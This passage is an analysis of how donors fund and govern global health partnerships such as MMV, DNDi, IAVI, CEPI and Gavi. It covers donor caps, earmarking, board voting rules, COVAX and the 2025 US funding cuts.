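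A PDP also has to negotiate with companies, which own many of the compounds and most of the factories. In a typical deal, the company contributes compounds or staff and agrees to supply poor countries at an affordable price, and in return it may keep the right to sell the product elsewhere. CEPI, a later fund for epidemic vaccines, has to strike similar bargains. Banerji and Pecoul describe DNDi's written patent policy, in which DNDi accepts that patents exist but insists that patients who need its products can get and afford those products. Partners can contribute a lot without giving money. DNDi valued the free work and goods it received in 2025 at €16.0 million, equal to about a third of its cash income.

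### Medicines for Malaria Venture and the Gates Foundation

The Gates Foundation has backed MMV almost from the beginning. Its most recent large grant was $180 million over 59 months, according to the Gates Foundation's *MMV Medicines for Malaria Venture* (2024). Earlier grant records with the same title list $25 million in 2000, $40 million in 2003 and $137 million in 2005. The foundation gave another $115 million in 2009, according to Science|Business' *Malaria charity receives $115 million from the Gates Foundation* (2009). These five grants alone total $497 million. The $180 million grant averages about $37 million a year, roughly two thirds of DNDi's total income in 2025.

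Despite this dependence, MMV seems fairly free to choose which drugs it develops. The stated purpose of the 2024 grant is simply to develop new drugs to prevent and treat malaria. MMV's directors are chosen for their expertise in science, public health, business or fundraising, according to Wikipedia's *Medicines for Malaria Venture*, and a committee of scientists helps to identify projects. The Gates Foundation therefore has great power over how much money goes to malaria drugs, but MMV decides which ones under the grant's terms. MMV's purpose limits it to malaria, so a donor that cares more about tuberculosis has to fund another organization.

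By 2009 MMV had more than 50 projects, 10 of them in clinical trials, according to GEN's *Gates Foundation Pledges $115M to Medicines for Malaria Venture*. That year it and the Swiss company Novartis launched Coartem Dispersible, a children's version of an existing malaria drug. In 2006 MMV had also begun working to get its products to patients, according to MMV (2009). Grand Challenges, by contrast, paid mostly for inventions and discovered only later how hard it was to introduce them.

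In July 2025 the Swiss regulator approved Coartem Baby, the first malaria treatment for infants who weigh less than 5 kilograms. That November, Novartis and MMV reported the results of a large African trial of GanLum, which combines a new compound with an older drug. GanLum cured 97.4% of patients, compared with 94.0% for the standard treatment. The difference is small, but resistance to the standard treatment is spreading in Africa, and a drug that works in a new way could still cure patients when the old one fails. Malaria killed more than 610,000 people in 2024, about three quarters of them children under five, according to Health Policy Watch's *Can we win the malaria arms race*.

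GanLum's results came 25 years after the first Gates grant. Few governments could have promised to fund such a programme for that long. The Gates Foundation didn't promise to either, but it kept renewing its grants.

### DNDi and the 25% limit

DNDi grew out of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity whose doctors often had only old or toxic drugs to give their patients. The other founders include the Indian Council of Medical Research, the Kenya Medical Research Institute and the Institut Pasteur in France. MSF has given DNDi about €99 million since 2003. MSF's then president, Christos Christou, sat on DNDi's audit committee until June 2025. DNDi's board members are volunteers who approve its yearly plan and budget.

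DNDi says it caps each donor's contribution at 25% of its overall budget, because financial independence lets it work where the needs are greatest. The rule may be less rigid in practice, since DNDi's *Advocacy, Communications & Fundraising* gives the 2015 limit as "around 25%".

The table uses figures from DNDi's *2025 Financial Report* (2026). Total income that year was €48.5 million, down from €57.1 million in 2024.

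| Donor | Income in 2025 | Share of income | Mostly earmarked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | €9.4 million | 19% | No |
| Germany (two ministries) | €7.1 million | 15% | Yes |
| Wellcome | €4.4 million | 9% | Yes |
| European Union programmes | €4.3 million | 9% | Yes |
| Gates Foundation | €3.8 million | 8% | Yes |
| Netherlands | €2.8 million | 6% | No |
| MSF | €2.0 million | 4% | No |

Every donor was well below the limit in 2025. Since DNDi was founded, Britain has committed 22% of the public and private contributions and the Gates Foundation 15%.

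The limit protects DNDi from losing most of its money at once, but a strict limit can also make a general downturn worse. A donor at 25% can give only €1 for every €3 that the others give. If the others give €36 million, it can give at most €12 million. If they cut their total to €30 million, its maximum falls to €10 million, even if it is willing to fill the gap.

### Core money and earmarked money

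The limit also covers only the total a donor contributes, not how DNDi may spend it. DNDi prefers core money, which it can spend on any part of its work, but most donors prefer to earmark their contributions. Only 38% of the contributions DNDi recorded in 2025 were unrestricted.

Donors have good reasons to earmark. A foundation with a river blindness programme wants its grant spent on that disease, and a minister can defend funding a named drug in parliament more easily than funding a share of an organisation's general costs. Earmarking also stops a PDP from quietly dropping a difficult disease.

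But earmarking can give a small donor a lot of power over a particular disease. The Gates Foundation supplied only 8% of DNDi's income in 2025, yet it paid for half of the work on acoziborole, a new drug for sleeping sickness. It also cut a grant for river blindness and related diseases from $8.2 million to $2 million that year. A cut to an earmarked grant falls on the disease it funds, however promising the science is, whereas a board can spread a cut in core funding over its whole portfolio or take it from the weakest project.

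The Gates funding for acoziborole may have changed DNDi's overall priorities less than these figures suggest, because DNDi would probably have paid for part of such an advanced project anyway. Only €0.2 million of Britain's core funding went to acoziborole. Much more went to regional offices, early research and project coordination, which donors seldom earmark money for.

DNDi depends on very few donors for this flexible money. Britain supplied 55% of it in 2025, because DNDi does not apply the 25% limit to core money alone. Britain has been cutting its aid budget, and at the end of 2025 its remaining commitments to DNDi were €11.4 million, little more than it gave that year. DNDi lists "donor exit" first among its main risks.

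DNDi's accounts give some support to the idea that core donors are more loyal, which would strengthen its argument that core money is better. Core (unrestricted) contributions rose from €16.0 million to €17.2 million in 2025, while restricted ones fell from €37.3 million to €27.7 million. But DNDi records restricted money as its projects reach agreed milestones, so some of that fall may reflect slower work rather than donors leaving.

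A successful drug can also bring in money that no donor controls. DNDi worked with the French company Sanofi to develop fexinidazole, the first all-pill treatment for both stages of sleeping sickness. When the US regulator approved the drug, it also granted a priority review voucher, which entitles the holder to a faster review of another drug. Companies pay large sums for these vouchers. DNDi's share was worth €39 million, and the last €28.3 million arrived in February 2025. The voucher is a form of pull funding because it is granted only if a drug succeeds.

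Acoziborole would be even easier to use, because patients take it only once. In a trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Guinea, published in 2022, treatment succeeded in about 95% of patients with advanced disease. The trial had no comparison group, but the result is convincing because advanced sleeping sickness is almost always fatal without treatment. In 2025 DNDi spent about €5 million on the drug, and Sanofi helped pay to register it.

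DNDi counts fourteen new treatments for six diseases so far. By 2011 it had spent about €100 million developing the first four, which were new combinations of existing drugs, and building a portfolio of new drug candidates. The drug industry was then putting the cost of a single new drug at over $1.2 billion. Comparing the two figures overstates DNDi's savings, because the industry's figure is for new drugs rather than combinations. Still, combining existing drugs was a cheap way to help patients quickly while the search for new compounds continued.

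### IAVI and the search for an HIV vaccine

IAVI has the hardest scientific task of the three. Nearly 30 years after it was founded, there is still no licensed HIV vaccine, and none of the HIV vaccines in its pipeline has gone beyond the first phase of human trials, according to IAVI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

HIV mutates so quickly that ordinary antibodies soon stop recognising it. A few people with HIV eventually make broadly neutralizing antibodies, which can attack many forms of the virus. IAVI wants to use a series of vaccines to train the immune system to make these antibodies, starting with the rare cells that have the potential to produce them. In two small trials published in May 2025, vaccines made with mRNA produced the early immune response at least as well as vaccines made of protein. The trials tested only the first steps of the series and did not test whether it protects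 anyone from HIV.

IAVI depended on two donors much more heavily than DNDi would allow. In 2024 US government agencies supplied $61.6 million, about 47% of its revenue, according to IAVI's *Audit Report on the Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025). A private foundation that the accounts don't name supplied another $35.0 million, or 26%. It is probably the Gates Foundation, which has funded IAVI since 1998.

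Neither the US aid agency nor the Gates Foundation had an official on IAVI's 13-member board in 2024. Most members came from universities, drug companies and other health organisations. But the chair, Eric Goosby, had run PEPFAR, the US government's overseas HIV programme, which paid for IAVI's largest HIV programme.

Donors could still influence which diseases IAVI worked on by funding some and not others. By 2024 it spent 30% of its programme money on emerging diseases such as Lassa fever, and CEPI was paying for the Lassa trial. In 2025 a vaccine against Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, entered the last phase of trials, well ahead of any of the HIV vaccines. These diseases killed far fewer people than HIV, but rich countries worry about them spreading. Still, the work was not necessarily a distraction, because it spread IAVI's risks over more than one scientific idea and gave it a better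 chance of delivering some vaccine.

### What the US cuts did to IAVI

On 26 February 2025 the US Agency for International Development sent IAVI a termination notice for ADVANCE, a programme of HIV vaccine research in Africa and India that had run for nearly 20 years. The next day IAVI announced the programme's closure and staff cuts (IAVI, 2025).

GHTC (2026), an account by a coalition that lobbies for global health research, reports that an HIV vaccine trial stopped just as clinics in Rwanda, Kenya and South Africa were starting to screen volunteers. The trial's vaccines later expired, and staff had to throw them away. A study of HIV prevention among 1,200 girls and young women also ended partway through, and hundreds of participants in Uganda and Zambia lost the drugs it was giving them. South Africa's government paid to continue a smaller version of its part. IAVI laid off about 90% of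 the programme's staff and used its own limited funds to preserve a collection of samples that HIV researchers around the world rely on.

African researchers lost other grants too. The South African scientist Glenda Gray lost $45 million from the same US agency for HIV vaccine research (IAVI, 2025). The US government also ended its support for HIV vaccine research groups led by Scripps and Duke University. A health department spokesperson told NPR that "complex and duplicative health programs" were diluting taxpayers' money (WFDD, 2025). There probably was some duplication, since the two groups were pursuing the same kind of antibody. But that is a reason to merge programmes or let one run out, and it hardly explains stopping a trial after paying for the vaccines.

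Other donors did not make up the loss. The next table shows IAVI's grants and contributions, excluding money that donors had restricted to later use. The figures come from ProcurementExpress' copies of IAVI's federal audit filings, *Audit 364659* (2025) and *Audit 409438* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | $61.6 million | $27.9 million | −55% |
| All other donors | $64.4 million | $50.6 million | −21% |
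| Total | $125.9 million | $78.4 million | −38% |

At least $12.4 million of the US money that remained in 2025 came from BARDA, an agency that prepares the United States for epidemics and biological attacks. The US government seems to have been less likely to cut funding for protecting Americans from such threats than funding for HIV work in Africa.

IAVI would not clearly have been better off with a limit like DNDi's. It received $64.4 million from other donors in 2024, so a 25% limit would have allowed it to take only $21.5 million from the US government. Its total would have been about $86 million, not much more than the $78 million it had after the cuts. The limit would have cost IAVI about $40 million in 2024, and probably large sums in many earlier years, to avoid a loss that came only in 2025.

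So IAVI was probably right to take the money. But a fall from $126 million to $78 million in one year does far more damage than a steady $86 million would have done, because it ends trials early and puts people out of work with almost no warning. IAVI could have prepared without turning money down, for instance by setting aside enough to finish any trial that had already enrolled volunteers. At the end of 2024 its board had about $28 million in reserve, less than half of what the US government had provided that year.

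## CEPI and the pooled funding of epidemic vaccines

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) pays companies, universities and non-profits such as IAVI to develop vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics. Its general fund pools money from governments and foundations, so they have less control over individual projects than DNDi's donors, many of whom earmark their money.

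### How Ebola led to CEPI

The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 and 2015 killed more than 11,300 people before there was an effective vaccine, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Global coalition aims to outpace epidemics with new vaccines*. Canadian government scientists had made a promising candidate about ten years earlier, but nobody had paid to test it in large trials. A company developing such a vaccine can't predict when the next outbreak will come or whether it will last long enough for a trial, and the likely buyers are poor.

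Four expert reports on the epidemic called for a new way to develop such vaccines in advance. According to the World Economic Forum's *CEPI Initiative Aims to Prepare Vaccines to Speed Up Global Response* (2017), some of CEPI's backers worked out the idea in Davos in 2016 and launched CEPI there on 18 January 2017. CEPI first targeted MERS, Lassa fever and Nipah virus, and wanted two promising vaccines against each disease before an epidemic began.

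CEPI's founders were the governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the World Economic Forum. The $460 million announced at the launch came from Norway, the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and two governments that were not founders, Germany and Japan. India had not yet decided how much to give, and the Forum's role was to bring people together. The table shows what CEPI (2017) listed at the time.

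| Funder | Amount promised | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $125 million | Five years |
| Norway | About $120 million (1 billion kroner) | Five years |
| Wellcome | $100 million | Five years |
| Gates Foundation | $100 million | Five years |
| Germany | About $10.6 million (€10 million) | 2017 only, with more planned |

These sums come to about $456 million, and the two foundations account for 44% of it. Most of the money was due over several years. Investors later bought bonds backed by Norway's future payments, which let CEPI spend some of that money sooner.

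CEPI hoped to raise $1 billion by the end of 2017 to fund its first five years. Devex reported that a year after the launch, CEPI had $625 million, and Belgium, Australia and Canada had joined. By March 2019 it had $750 million, according to *Battle over CEPI's access to vaccines policy deepens* (Ravelo, 2019).

Donors gave CEPI less than it asked for even during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2022 it sought $3.5 billion for its next five years and raised just over $1.5 billion at its replenishment, Devex reported. Richard Hatchett, CEPI's chief executive, said several likely donors hadn't been ready to announce a sum. Some governments also pledged for less than the full five years.

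### Twelve votes

CEPI's *Articles of Association* (2025) give the board twelve voting members. Government investors choose three, and foundations choose one. The board elects the other eight as individuals, after a committee nominates them. WHO can send someone to speak at meetings but not to vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority of the members attending. If all twelve attend, the four investors need at least three independents to reach seven votes, while the independents can win without any investors. The two foundations that promised 44% of the initial funding would now have to share one of the twelve votes with any other foundation that contributes.

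But the board can meet with only seven members, so if the four investors and only three independents attended, the investors could win a vote by four to three.

A few decisions need nine of the twelve votes, including borrowing money, merging with another organisation and removing a member for misconduct. The four investors can block any of these by voting together, because the independents have only eight votes.

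Neither the investors nor the independent board members can rewrite the rules to give themselves more seats without the other group's consent. An amendment needs two thirds of a wider meeting of board members and investors. It also needs separate majorities of the independent members and of the Investors Council, on which every contributor to the general fund has a seat.

This protects CEPI from donors who want to direct grants to their own companies or universities. But it also means the board largely chooses its own successors. If the independent members make poor decisions for years, donors can complain, elect different people to their own four seats or stop paying, but they can't replace the other eight.

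An investor that misses a payment becomes an observer on the council, without a vote or access to board papers, and must leave if it still hasn't paid after six months. Donors who give only to earmarked projects outside the general fund don't get a council seat.

### What happens to grants of $40, $80 and $120 million

CEPI's managers identify and select projects through an internal body, according to the *Portfolio Strategy & Management Board Terms of reference* (2025). Who then approves a proposal depends on its size.

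| Proposed grant | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| $40 million | The Executive and Investment Committee |
| $80 million | The board |
| $120 million | The Investors Council, then the board |

Under CEPI's March 2026 rules, the Executive and Investment Committee can approve up to $50 million. The board appoints the committee's members, usually including at least four board members, and the committee normally meets every month. It needs only three board members present to make a decision. The rules don't reserve a seat for a donor, so the $40 million grant could go ahead without any donor voting on it.

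The $80 million proposal is too large for the committee, so it goes to the full board. The investors can argue against it there, but they can't defeat it if all the independents attend and support it.

The $120 million proposal needs the council's approval before the board can make the final decision. Each investor has one vote on the council. Under CEPI's *Investors Council Terms of Reference* (2022), approval requires a majority of votes, and the investors in favour must also account for more than half of the money that council members have committed.

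Suppose the council has ten members. Two large investors have each committed 30% of the money, and eight small ones have each committed 5%.

| Investors in favour | Share of votes | Share of money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight small ones | 80% | 40% | Blocked |
| Both large ones | 20% | 60% | Blocked |
| One large and five small | 60% | 55% | Approved |
| Both large and four small | 60% | 80% | Approved |

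The two large investors can block a grant together, but neither can block it if everyone else supports it. The small investors can also block it together, because they have most of the votes. None of them can make the board approve a grant, since the council can only block a proposal or let it through.

CEPI counts money from earlier strategy periods at half its value. An investor that gave $100 million in the last period and $40 million in this one has the same weight as a new investor giving $90 million. This rewards loyalty a little, but a donor can't keep most of its influence through past gifts alone.

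The $100 million limit applies to a single proposal, so managers could in theory split the $120 million grant into two of $60 million and avoid the council. They would still need the board's approval. Council members receive the board's papers when the board does, so they would probably notice the split.

The council elects the investors' board members by a similar method, with governments and foundations voting separately. If no candidate has a majority of both votes and money, CEPI holds a second round and averages the two percentages. A candidate with 60% of the votes and 30% of the money would lose, 45% to 55%, to one with 40% of the votes and 70% of the money.

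### The dispute over access

CEPI promises equitable access, which it defines as getting vaccines first to the people who need them to end an outbreak, whether or not they can pay. Its board adopted the original policy on this in February 2017, setting out what CEPI expected from the companies it funded, including how they would set prices and handle intellectual property.

In December 2018 the board replaced it with a two-page policy that left out many of those details. In the original policy, CEPI had promised to publish a summary of the access terms in each agreement, unless the board approved an exception. The new policy mentioned only summaries from CEPI's staff to help the board oversee the agreements.

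MSF, the medical charity that helped found DNDi, led the criticism. Its president, Joanne Liu, had opposed an earlier draft at a board meeting in October 2018, just before her term on the board ended. Katy Athersuch of MSF's access campaign told Ravelo that the adopted policy was even weaker and had "zero detail pretty much". She objected that the board would see only summaries of the agreements, and only after CEPI had signed them.

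Athersuch also said that only seven voting members were present for the decision. Peter Piot, a co-discoverer of Ebola, and the Indian vaccine scientist Gagandeep Kang were among those absent, and she argued that they would have spoken up for developing countries. CEPI replied that three members could not attend, and that everyone had received the policy in writing the month before with a request for comments.

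Kang defended the change, saying that the board had discussed the policy at length in person, by email and by phone, and that people should trust CEPI's managers to negotiate good terms. Her support weakens the complaint about attendance, because she was one of the two absent members MSF named. In March 2019 the board considered MSF's objections and kept the new policy. Its chair, Jane Halton, said CEPI would regularly publish details of how its agreements would achieve access.

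There is a reasonable case for flexible terms, because CEPI needs companies to accept its money and one with a valuable technology can refuse if the conditions are too strict. A small company with no other backer may accept terms that a large one would reject. But flexibility makes it hard for outsiders to tell a necessary compromise from a poor negotiation. That was a good reason to publish more about the agreements, yet CEPI's new policy promised to publish less.

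MSF was also unhappy that nobody on the board represented civil society after Liu left, and that a vaccine executive at Takeda chaired the committee looking for new board members. CEPI pointed out that the committee had four other members, including officials from the Gates Foundation and the German government.

### What CEPI got from vaccine makers during COVID-19

The pandemic tested the flexible policy within about a year. CEPI signed an agreement with Moderna on 23 January 2020, a week before WHO declared an international emergency. A fund that first had to collect a new contribution from each donor could hardly have moved so quickly.

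To save time, CEPI often negotiated in two steps. It first gave a developer money to start work, with only broad expectations about access. If the vaccine looked promising, a second agreement provided much more money with stricter conditions. These included regular progress checks and a "public health licence", which could let CEPI have someone else make the vaccine if the developer wouldn't supply it.

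The weakness of this approach is that a successful developer may not need the second agreement. The review of CEPI's contracts lists no second-step agreement with Moderna, which soon had far more money from the US government. By the time of the review, only one of the vaccines with second-step agreements had WHO's emergency approval, which COVAX, the international scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, required before it could distribute a vaccine.

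CEPI commissioned the review from the O'Neill Institute at Georgetown University and published it (CEPI, 2022). The reviewers read 28 agreements with 17 partners and concluded that CEPI had a "nuanced, robust commitment" to access. CEPI got its best terms from universities and from newer, smaller companies. It also had to compete with governments that wanted their own deals with the same manufacturers.

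CEPI's staff disagreed about the two-step method. Some told the reviewers that a pandemic justified supporting any promising vaccine immediately. Others thought CEPI could have asked for modest concessions in the first agreement. The second group seem to have been right, at least about companies that badly needed the money, but Moderna might have refused.

The reviewers also found inconsistent promises in the contracts. Some required affordable prices or access regardless of ability to pay, while others protected a company from any financial loss. These promises could lead to very different prices for the same vaccine. Terms such as "best efforts" were vague, though the reviewers saw them as part of an approach based on trust.

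Their governance recommendations included adding someone from civil society or another member from a poorer country to the board's access committee, and appointing an official to monitor whether partners published their results. They also wanted CEPI to keep negotiating prices itself, even when it worked with other international bodies.

The reviewers had access to confidential contracts, which makes their findings valuable. But they interviewed only nine people, all from CEPI's staff or its access committee, and CEPI arranged the interviews. They didn't interview the companies or the health ministries that were waiting for vaccines.

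In May 2022 CEPI appointed new board members, including Githinji Gitahi, who ran the African health charity Amref, and officials or scientists from Indonesia and Mali. MSF's Francisco Viegas welcomed some of the external review's recommendations but said the review wouldn't have been necessary if CEPI's contracts were public (Ravelo, 2022, *CEPI external review recommends civil society and LMIC representatives*). CEPI replied that it had no right to publish its partners' confidential information on its own, but that its board and investors could see the full agreements on request. It had published a summary of the access terms that February.

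### COVAX

CEPI, WHO and Gavi, an alliance that helps poorer countries buy vaccines, set up COVAX in 2020. CEPI funded vaccine development and manufacturing, Gavi ran the purchasing and WHO advised on how to share the doses. COVAX was meant to back several vaccines at once, so that no country had to guess which would work.

Richer countries could buy doses through COVAX with their own money. Donors paid for doses for 92 poorer countries and territories through a purchase fund that Gavi managed. Gavi named the fund the COVAX Advance Market Commitment, after an earlier scheme for pneumonia vaccines.

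COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not deliver its billionth until January 2022. It eventually delivered nearly 2 billion, but by then the worst of the pandemic was over (Ehigiator, 2026, *CEPI Unveils Five-Year Strategy to Strengthen Global Pandemic Preparedness, Seeks $2.5bn Investment*). The delay mattered most at the start. In mid-March 2021, about 67 countries, mostly in Africa and the Middle East, had not reported a single vaccination, according to *COVID-19 and Global Distributive Justice*.

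One cause was that rich governments had money ready and signed contracts with manufacturers while COVAX was still raising funds. Many joined COVAX but also bought directly, so they competed with it for early doses.

COVAX also relied heavily on one supplier. The Serum Institute of India was making the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine for much of the poorer world, and when infections surged in India in early 2021, the Indian government held back most exports. A contract with a manufacturer is of little use if its government blocks exports, so COVAX needed early supply from more countries as well as its range of vaccines.

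COVAX at first delivered only a small share of the Oxford vaccine. According to CEPI's review, AstraZeneca and its partners had supplied 2 billion doses worldwide by 16 November 2021, two thirds of them to poorer countries. Just over 175 million, or about 9% of the total, had gone through COVAX. Most of the doses for poorer countries therefore came by other routes, including India's production for its own people.

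The reviewers called this vaccine CEPI's most visible success apart from helping to establish COVAX, because it had reached more people and saved more lives than any other. CEPI deserves some credit because it supported the vaccine early. But the British government also paid for its development, and AstraZeneca had agreed to sell it without profit during the pandemic, so it is difficult to say how much CEPI's contract contributed to access.

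*The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) and the Partnerships* describes how CEPI took on more of the discussions with regulators and negotiations with manufacturers during the pandemic, on top of the work it had already agreed with its partners. For its next strategy, CEPI planned to require companies to offer COVAX the first chance to buy any COVID-19 vaccine output that CEPI had funded. This would have helped COVAX against rival buyers, but not against export bans.

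### The money from 2027

More than 30 national governments, the European Commission, Wellcome and the Gates Foundation have funded CEPI. In February 2026, CEPI announced a $3.6 billion strategy for 2027 to 2031. It had $1.1 billion and asked for the other $2.5 billion. Its main goal is to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. It also wants access to regional factories that could make one to two billion doses, which is a sensible response to COVAX's dependence on India.

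In May 2026 the European Commission promised up to €73.7 million for 2026 and 2027, according to WAM's *European Commission commits €74 million for international coalition to strengthen global health* (2026). Only part of that falls within the new strategy's period. On 21 September Norway promised $106 million and Britain up to $134 million (CEPI, 2026). Ethiopia also said it would keep contributing, but CEPI gave no figure.

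If all of that September money is new, it covers slightly less than 10% of the $2.5 billion. Norway pledged 1 billion kroner, the same as in 2017, but that sum is now worth less in dollars, and less again after nine years of inflation. Britain's pledge is more encouraging, given its aid cuts, although "up to" allows it to give less.

Meanwhile, the Democratic Republic of the Congo was facing the kind of epidemic that CEPI's founders had wanted to prevent. It was caused by Bundibugyo virus, a rarer type of Ebola with no licensed vaccine. By 13 September 2026 there were more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 reported deaths, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026).

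CEPI says its earlier investments let it mobilise staff and money within days of the international emergency declaration, and it is supporting five candidate vaccines. The world is probably better prepared than it was when Ebola reached West Africa. But in 2017 CEPI had promised only to look into vaccines for several types of Ebola, while it concentrated on MERS, Lassa and Nipah. Lassa and Nipah are still on its list for 2027. With a pooled fund, the board could have moved money to Bundibugyo virus at any time, but it would have had to choose that virus before anyone knew it would cause a large epidemic.

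## Gavi and its board of donors, recipients and agencies

Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, buys vaccines for poorer countries. Unlike CEPI, it mostly pays for vaccines that companies already make, such as those against measles, hepatitis B and pneumonia. Its board includes donors, recipient countries, UN agencies and vaccine companies.

Gavi started work in 2000. It has since given countries about $29 billion, excluding its spending on COVID-19 vaccines through COVAX, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* (2026). Gavi's *Annual progress report 2025* (2026) reports 1.3 billion children immunised and 23 million lives saved. The number of lives saved is an estimate that includes future deaths prevented, and governments would surely have bought some of the vaccines without Gavi's help.

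### How Gavi began

The Gates Foundation founded Gavi with WHO, UNICEF, the World Bank and the US government, according to the ONE Campaign, a group that lobbies for aid. The foundation's initial pledge gave Gavi money to offer countries early on, and governments added to it. President Clinton made the first US pledge in 2000, and the US made its first payment in 2001. Britain, the United States and Norway became the largest government donors, and the Gates Foundation is the largest private donor.

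It is hard to say how much government money the foundation's pledge attracted, because some of these governments would probably have paid for vaccines in another way. But a minister can more easily join a fund that already has money than help start one. A fund that buys for dozens of countries can also bargain for lower prices. Gavi says its influence helped cut the price of the HPV vaccine, which prevents cervical cancer, from $4.50 a dose in 2015 to $2.90 in 2022.

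### How countries take over the cost

Since 2008 Gavi has required countries to pay part of the cost of their vaccines, and their share rises as they grow richer. A country qualifies for support if its national income is no more than $1,820 per person, and 54 countries qualified in 2025. The poorest pay $0.20 a dose. Once a country leaves the World Bank's low-income group, its share of the price grows by 15% a year, for example from 10% to 11.5%. When its income passes $1,820 per person, it has eight years of shrinking support before it pays the full price.

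The table shows an invented vaccine that costs $2 a dose. The country spends five years in the middle stage.

| Stage | Country pays per dose | Gavi pays per dose |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | $0.20 | $1.80 |
| Fifth year of the middle stage | $0.35 | $1.65 |
| First year above the income limit | $0.40 | $1.60 |
| Fifth year above the limit | $1.20 | $0.80 |
| Eighth year above the limit | $1.80 | $0.20 |
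| After that | $2.00 | Nothing |

Most of the increase comes in the last eight years, when a health ministry has to find much more money every year. Nineteen countries have completed the change. It can also reverse, as it did in Nigeria and Timor-Leste, which regained eligibility. Gavi lowered their share of the cost to 80%, according to its *Board papers* (2026).

When the Gates Foundation handed over Avahan, it had to negotiate dates and budgets with one government. Gavi uses a formula, so every finance ministry knows years in advance roughly what it will owe. Countries have mostly paid, and in 2025 all met their obligations except six that had waivers. Gavi's *Vaccines Deliver Over U.S.$30 Billion in Economic Benefits for Lower-Income Countries* (2026) reports that countries contributed a record $301 million that year and that Gavi expects them to fund nearly half the cost of their vaccines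 between 2026 and 2030.

### Who sits on the board

The board has 28 seats, and everyone except the chief executive has a vote.

| Group | Seats |
|---|---|
| Donor governments | 5 |
| Recipient governments | 5 |
| Gates Foundation | 1 |
| WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank | 3 |
| Vaccine companies (one seat for rich countries, one for developing countries) | 2 |
| Civil society | 1 |
| Research and technical health institutes | 1 |
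| Independent individuals | 9 |
| Chief executive (no vote) | 1 |

Donor governments divide their five seats based on how much each has promised for the current five-year period. They form groups, each around a large donor, and a smaller donor in the group can supply the alternate, who stands in for the main member. In 2025, for example, Australia supplied an alternate in the American group and Canada one in the British group, according to Gavi's *Board papers* (2025). Recipient countries have regional groups, such as one for the eastern Mediterranean. A subcommittee recruits the independent members.

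The whole board then formally appoints each person, usually without a meeting. Gavi's staff circulate the name, and the appointment takes effect if nobody objects by a deadline. When Norway changed its member in December 2025, the other members had ten days to object. For larger decisions, a committee generally makes a recommendation to the full board. The board needs 14 members present to hold a meeting.

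The five donor governments and the Gates Foundation have six of the 27 votes. If everyone attends, they can't pass a decision by simple majority or block one that needs two thirds. The recipients, with five votes, can't do either. Both sides need support from the independents or the agencies, but only the donors can respond to a lost vote by giving less money next time.

### Whether recipients shape decisions

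Recipient countries have good opportunities to coordinate, because their representatives meet on their own before each board meeting and then jointly with the donors. In June 2026 the governance committee recommended that the board appoint Mekdes Daba, Ethiopia's health minister, as its vice chair. She would also chair the governance committee, which handles board appointments.

But the recipients themselves have asked for stronger representation on the board, more leading roles on its committees and a more diverse group of independent members. This suggests that these governments did not feel they had enough influence. Gavi set up a task force to consider the requests, and an outside firm is due to evaluate the board in 2026.

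The changes to countries' required contributions are also mixed evidence. An analysis for the July 2026 board meeting estimated that revisions since December 2024 had reduced these contributions by about $154 million in total. Yet 34 of the 56 countries in the analysis would pay more, and most of the savings would go to a few, including Nigeria, Kenya, Angola and Pakistan. Five members can't easily represent more than 50 governments when the same rule lowers what some pay and raises what others pay.

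None of this shows recipients outvoting donors on something the donors cared about. Recipients probably influence the details of Gavi's policies more than its total funding or main priorities. A board seat doesn't guarantee protection for other members either. In 2025 the board agreed to cut Gavi's funding for WHO and UNICEF by about 30%, although both have votes.

### Selling bonds against future aid

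Aid often arrives too slowly for a vaccination programme, so the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), which began in 2006, borrows against future aid. Donor governments commit to payments over many years, and IFFIm sells bonds backed by those commitments. Gavi can spend the proceeds immediately, and the donors' later payments repay the investors.

If a government promises to pay $10 million at the end of each year for ten years, and investors want 4% interest, IFFIm can raise about $81 million today, before fees and any reserve. The other $19 million goes on interest. Borrowing is worth that interest if early vaccination stops an epidemic, or if a large order persuades a manufacturer to build a factory, but not if the programme would have spent the money evenly over the decade anyway.

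IFFIm also makes it harder for a donor to leave. A new government that dislikes a vaccine programme can decline to renew an ordinary grant, but breaking a commitment that backs bonds would damage its standing with investors. This gives Gavi security, but later governments have to pay for vaccines used under their predecessors. The United States, where Congress votes on aid each year, doesn't contribute to IFFIm.

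In 2018 Norway asked to use IFFIm for CEPI. It had promised CEPI 1.6 billion kroner for 2017 to 2025, but CEPI expected to need the money sooner. The plan was to bring forward 600 million kroner (about $77 million) from the 2022–2025 payments to 2019, according to Gavi's *IFFIm and CEPI* (2018).

Gavi doesn't normally pay for vaccine research, so its staff attached conditions to the proposal. Norway would pay all the costs, and the deal mustn't harm Gavi's finances or set a precedent for funding research. A separate group would review CEPI's application, and Gavi's board would have no say in which vaccines CEPI chose. CEPI would report to the board twice a year.

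The timing was fortunate, because COVID-19 appeared at the end of 2019. But CEPI had to find other funding for the years when Norway's payments went to investors.

### The United States withdraws its money

Under the Biden administration, the US government gave Gavi $300 million in the 2024 financial year, its highest regular contribution, and pledged about $1.6 billion for 2026 to 2030. The US had supplied 13% of Gavi's funding since Gavi began, excluding COVAX.

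On 25 June 2025, while Gavi was holding a summit to raise money for those five years, US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the United States would stop contributing. He accused Gavi of ignoring vaccine safety but gave no evidence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration unfreezes $773 million for Gavi global vaccine effort*. Gavi replied that safety was its utmost concern.

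Congress had already appropriated $300 million for the 2025 financial year, and did so again for 2026, but the administration withheld both sums. The office of Senator Shaheen, a Democrat, later blamed the stalemate on "baseless obstructionism" by Kennedy. Republicans also pressed for the money, including Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee.

The United States kept its vote on the board for the rest of 2025. Its representative, Mark Lloyd, attended his first meeting in July, when the board was cutting its plans because of a funding shortage that his government had done much to cause.

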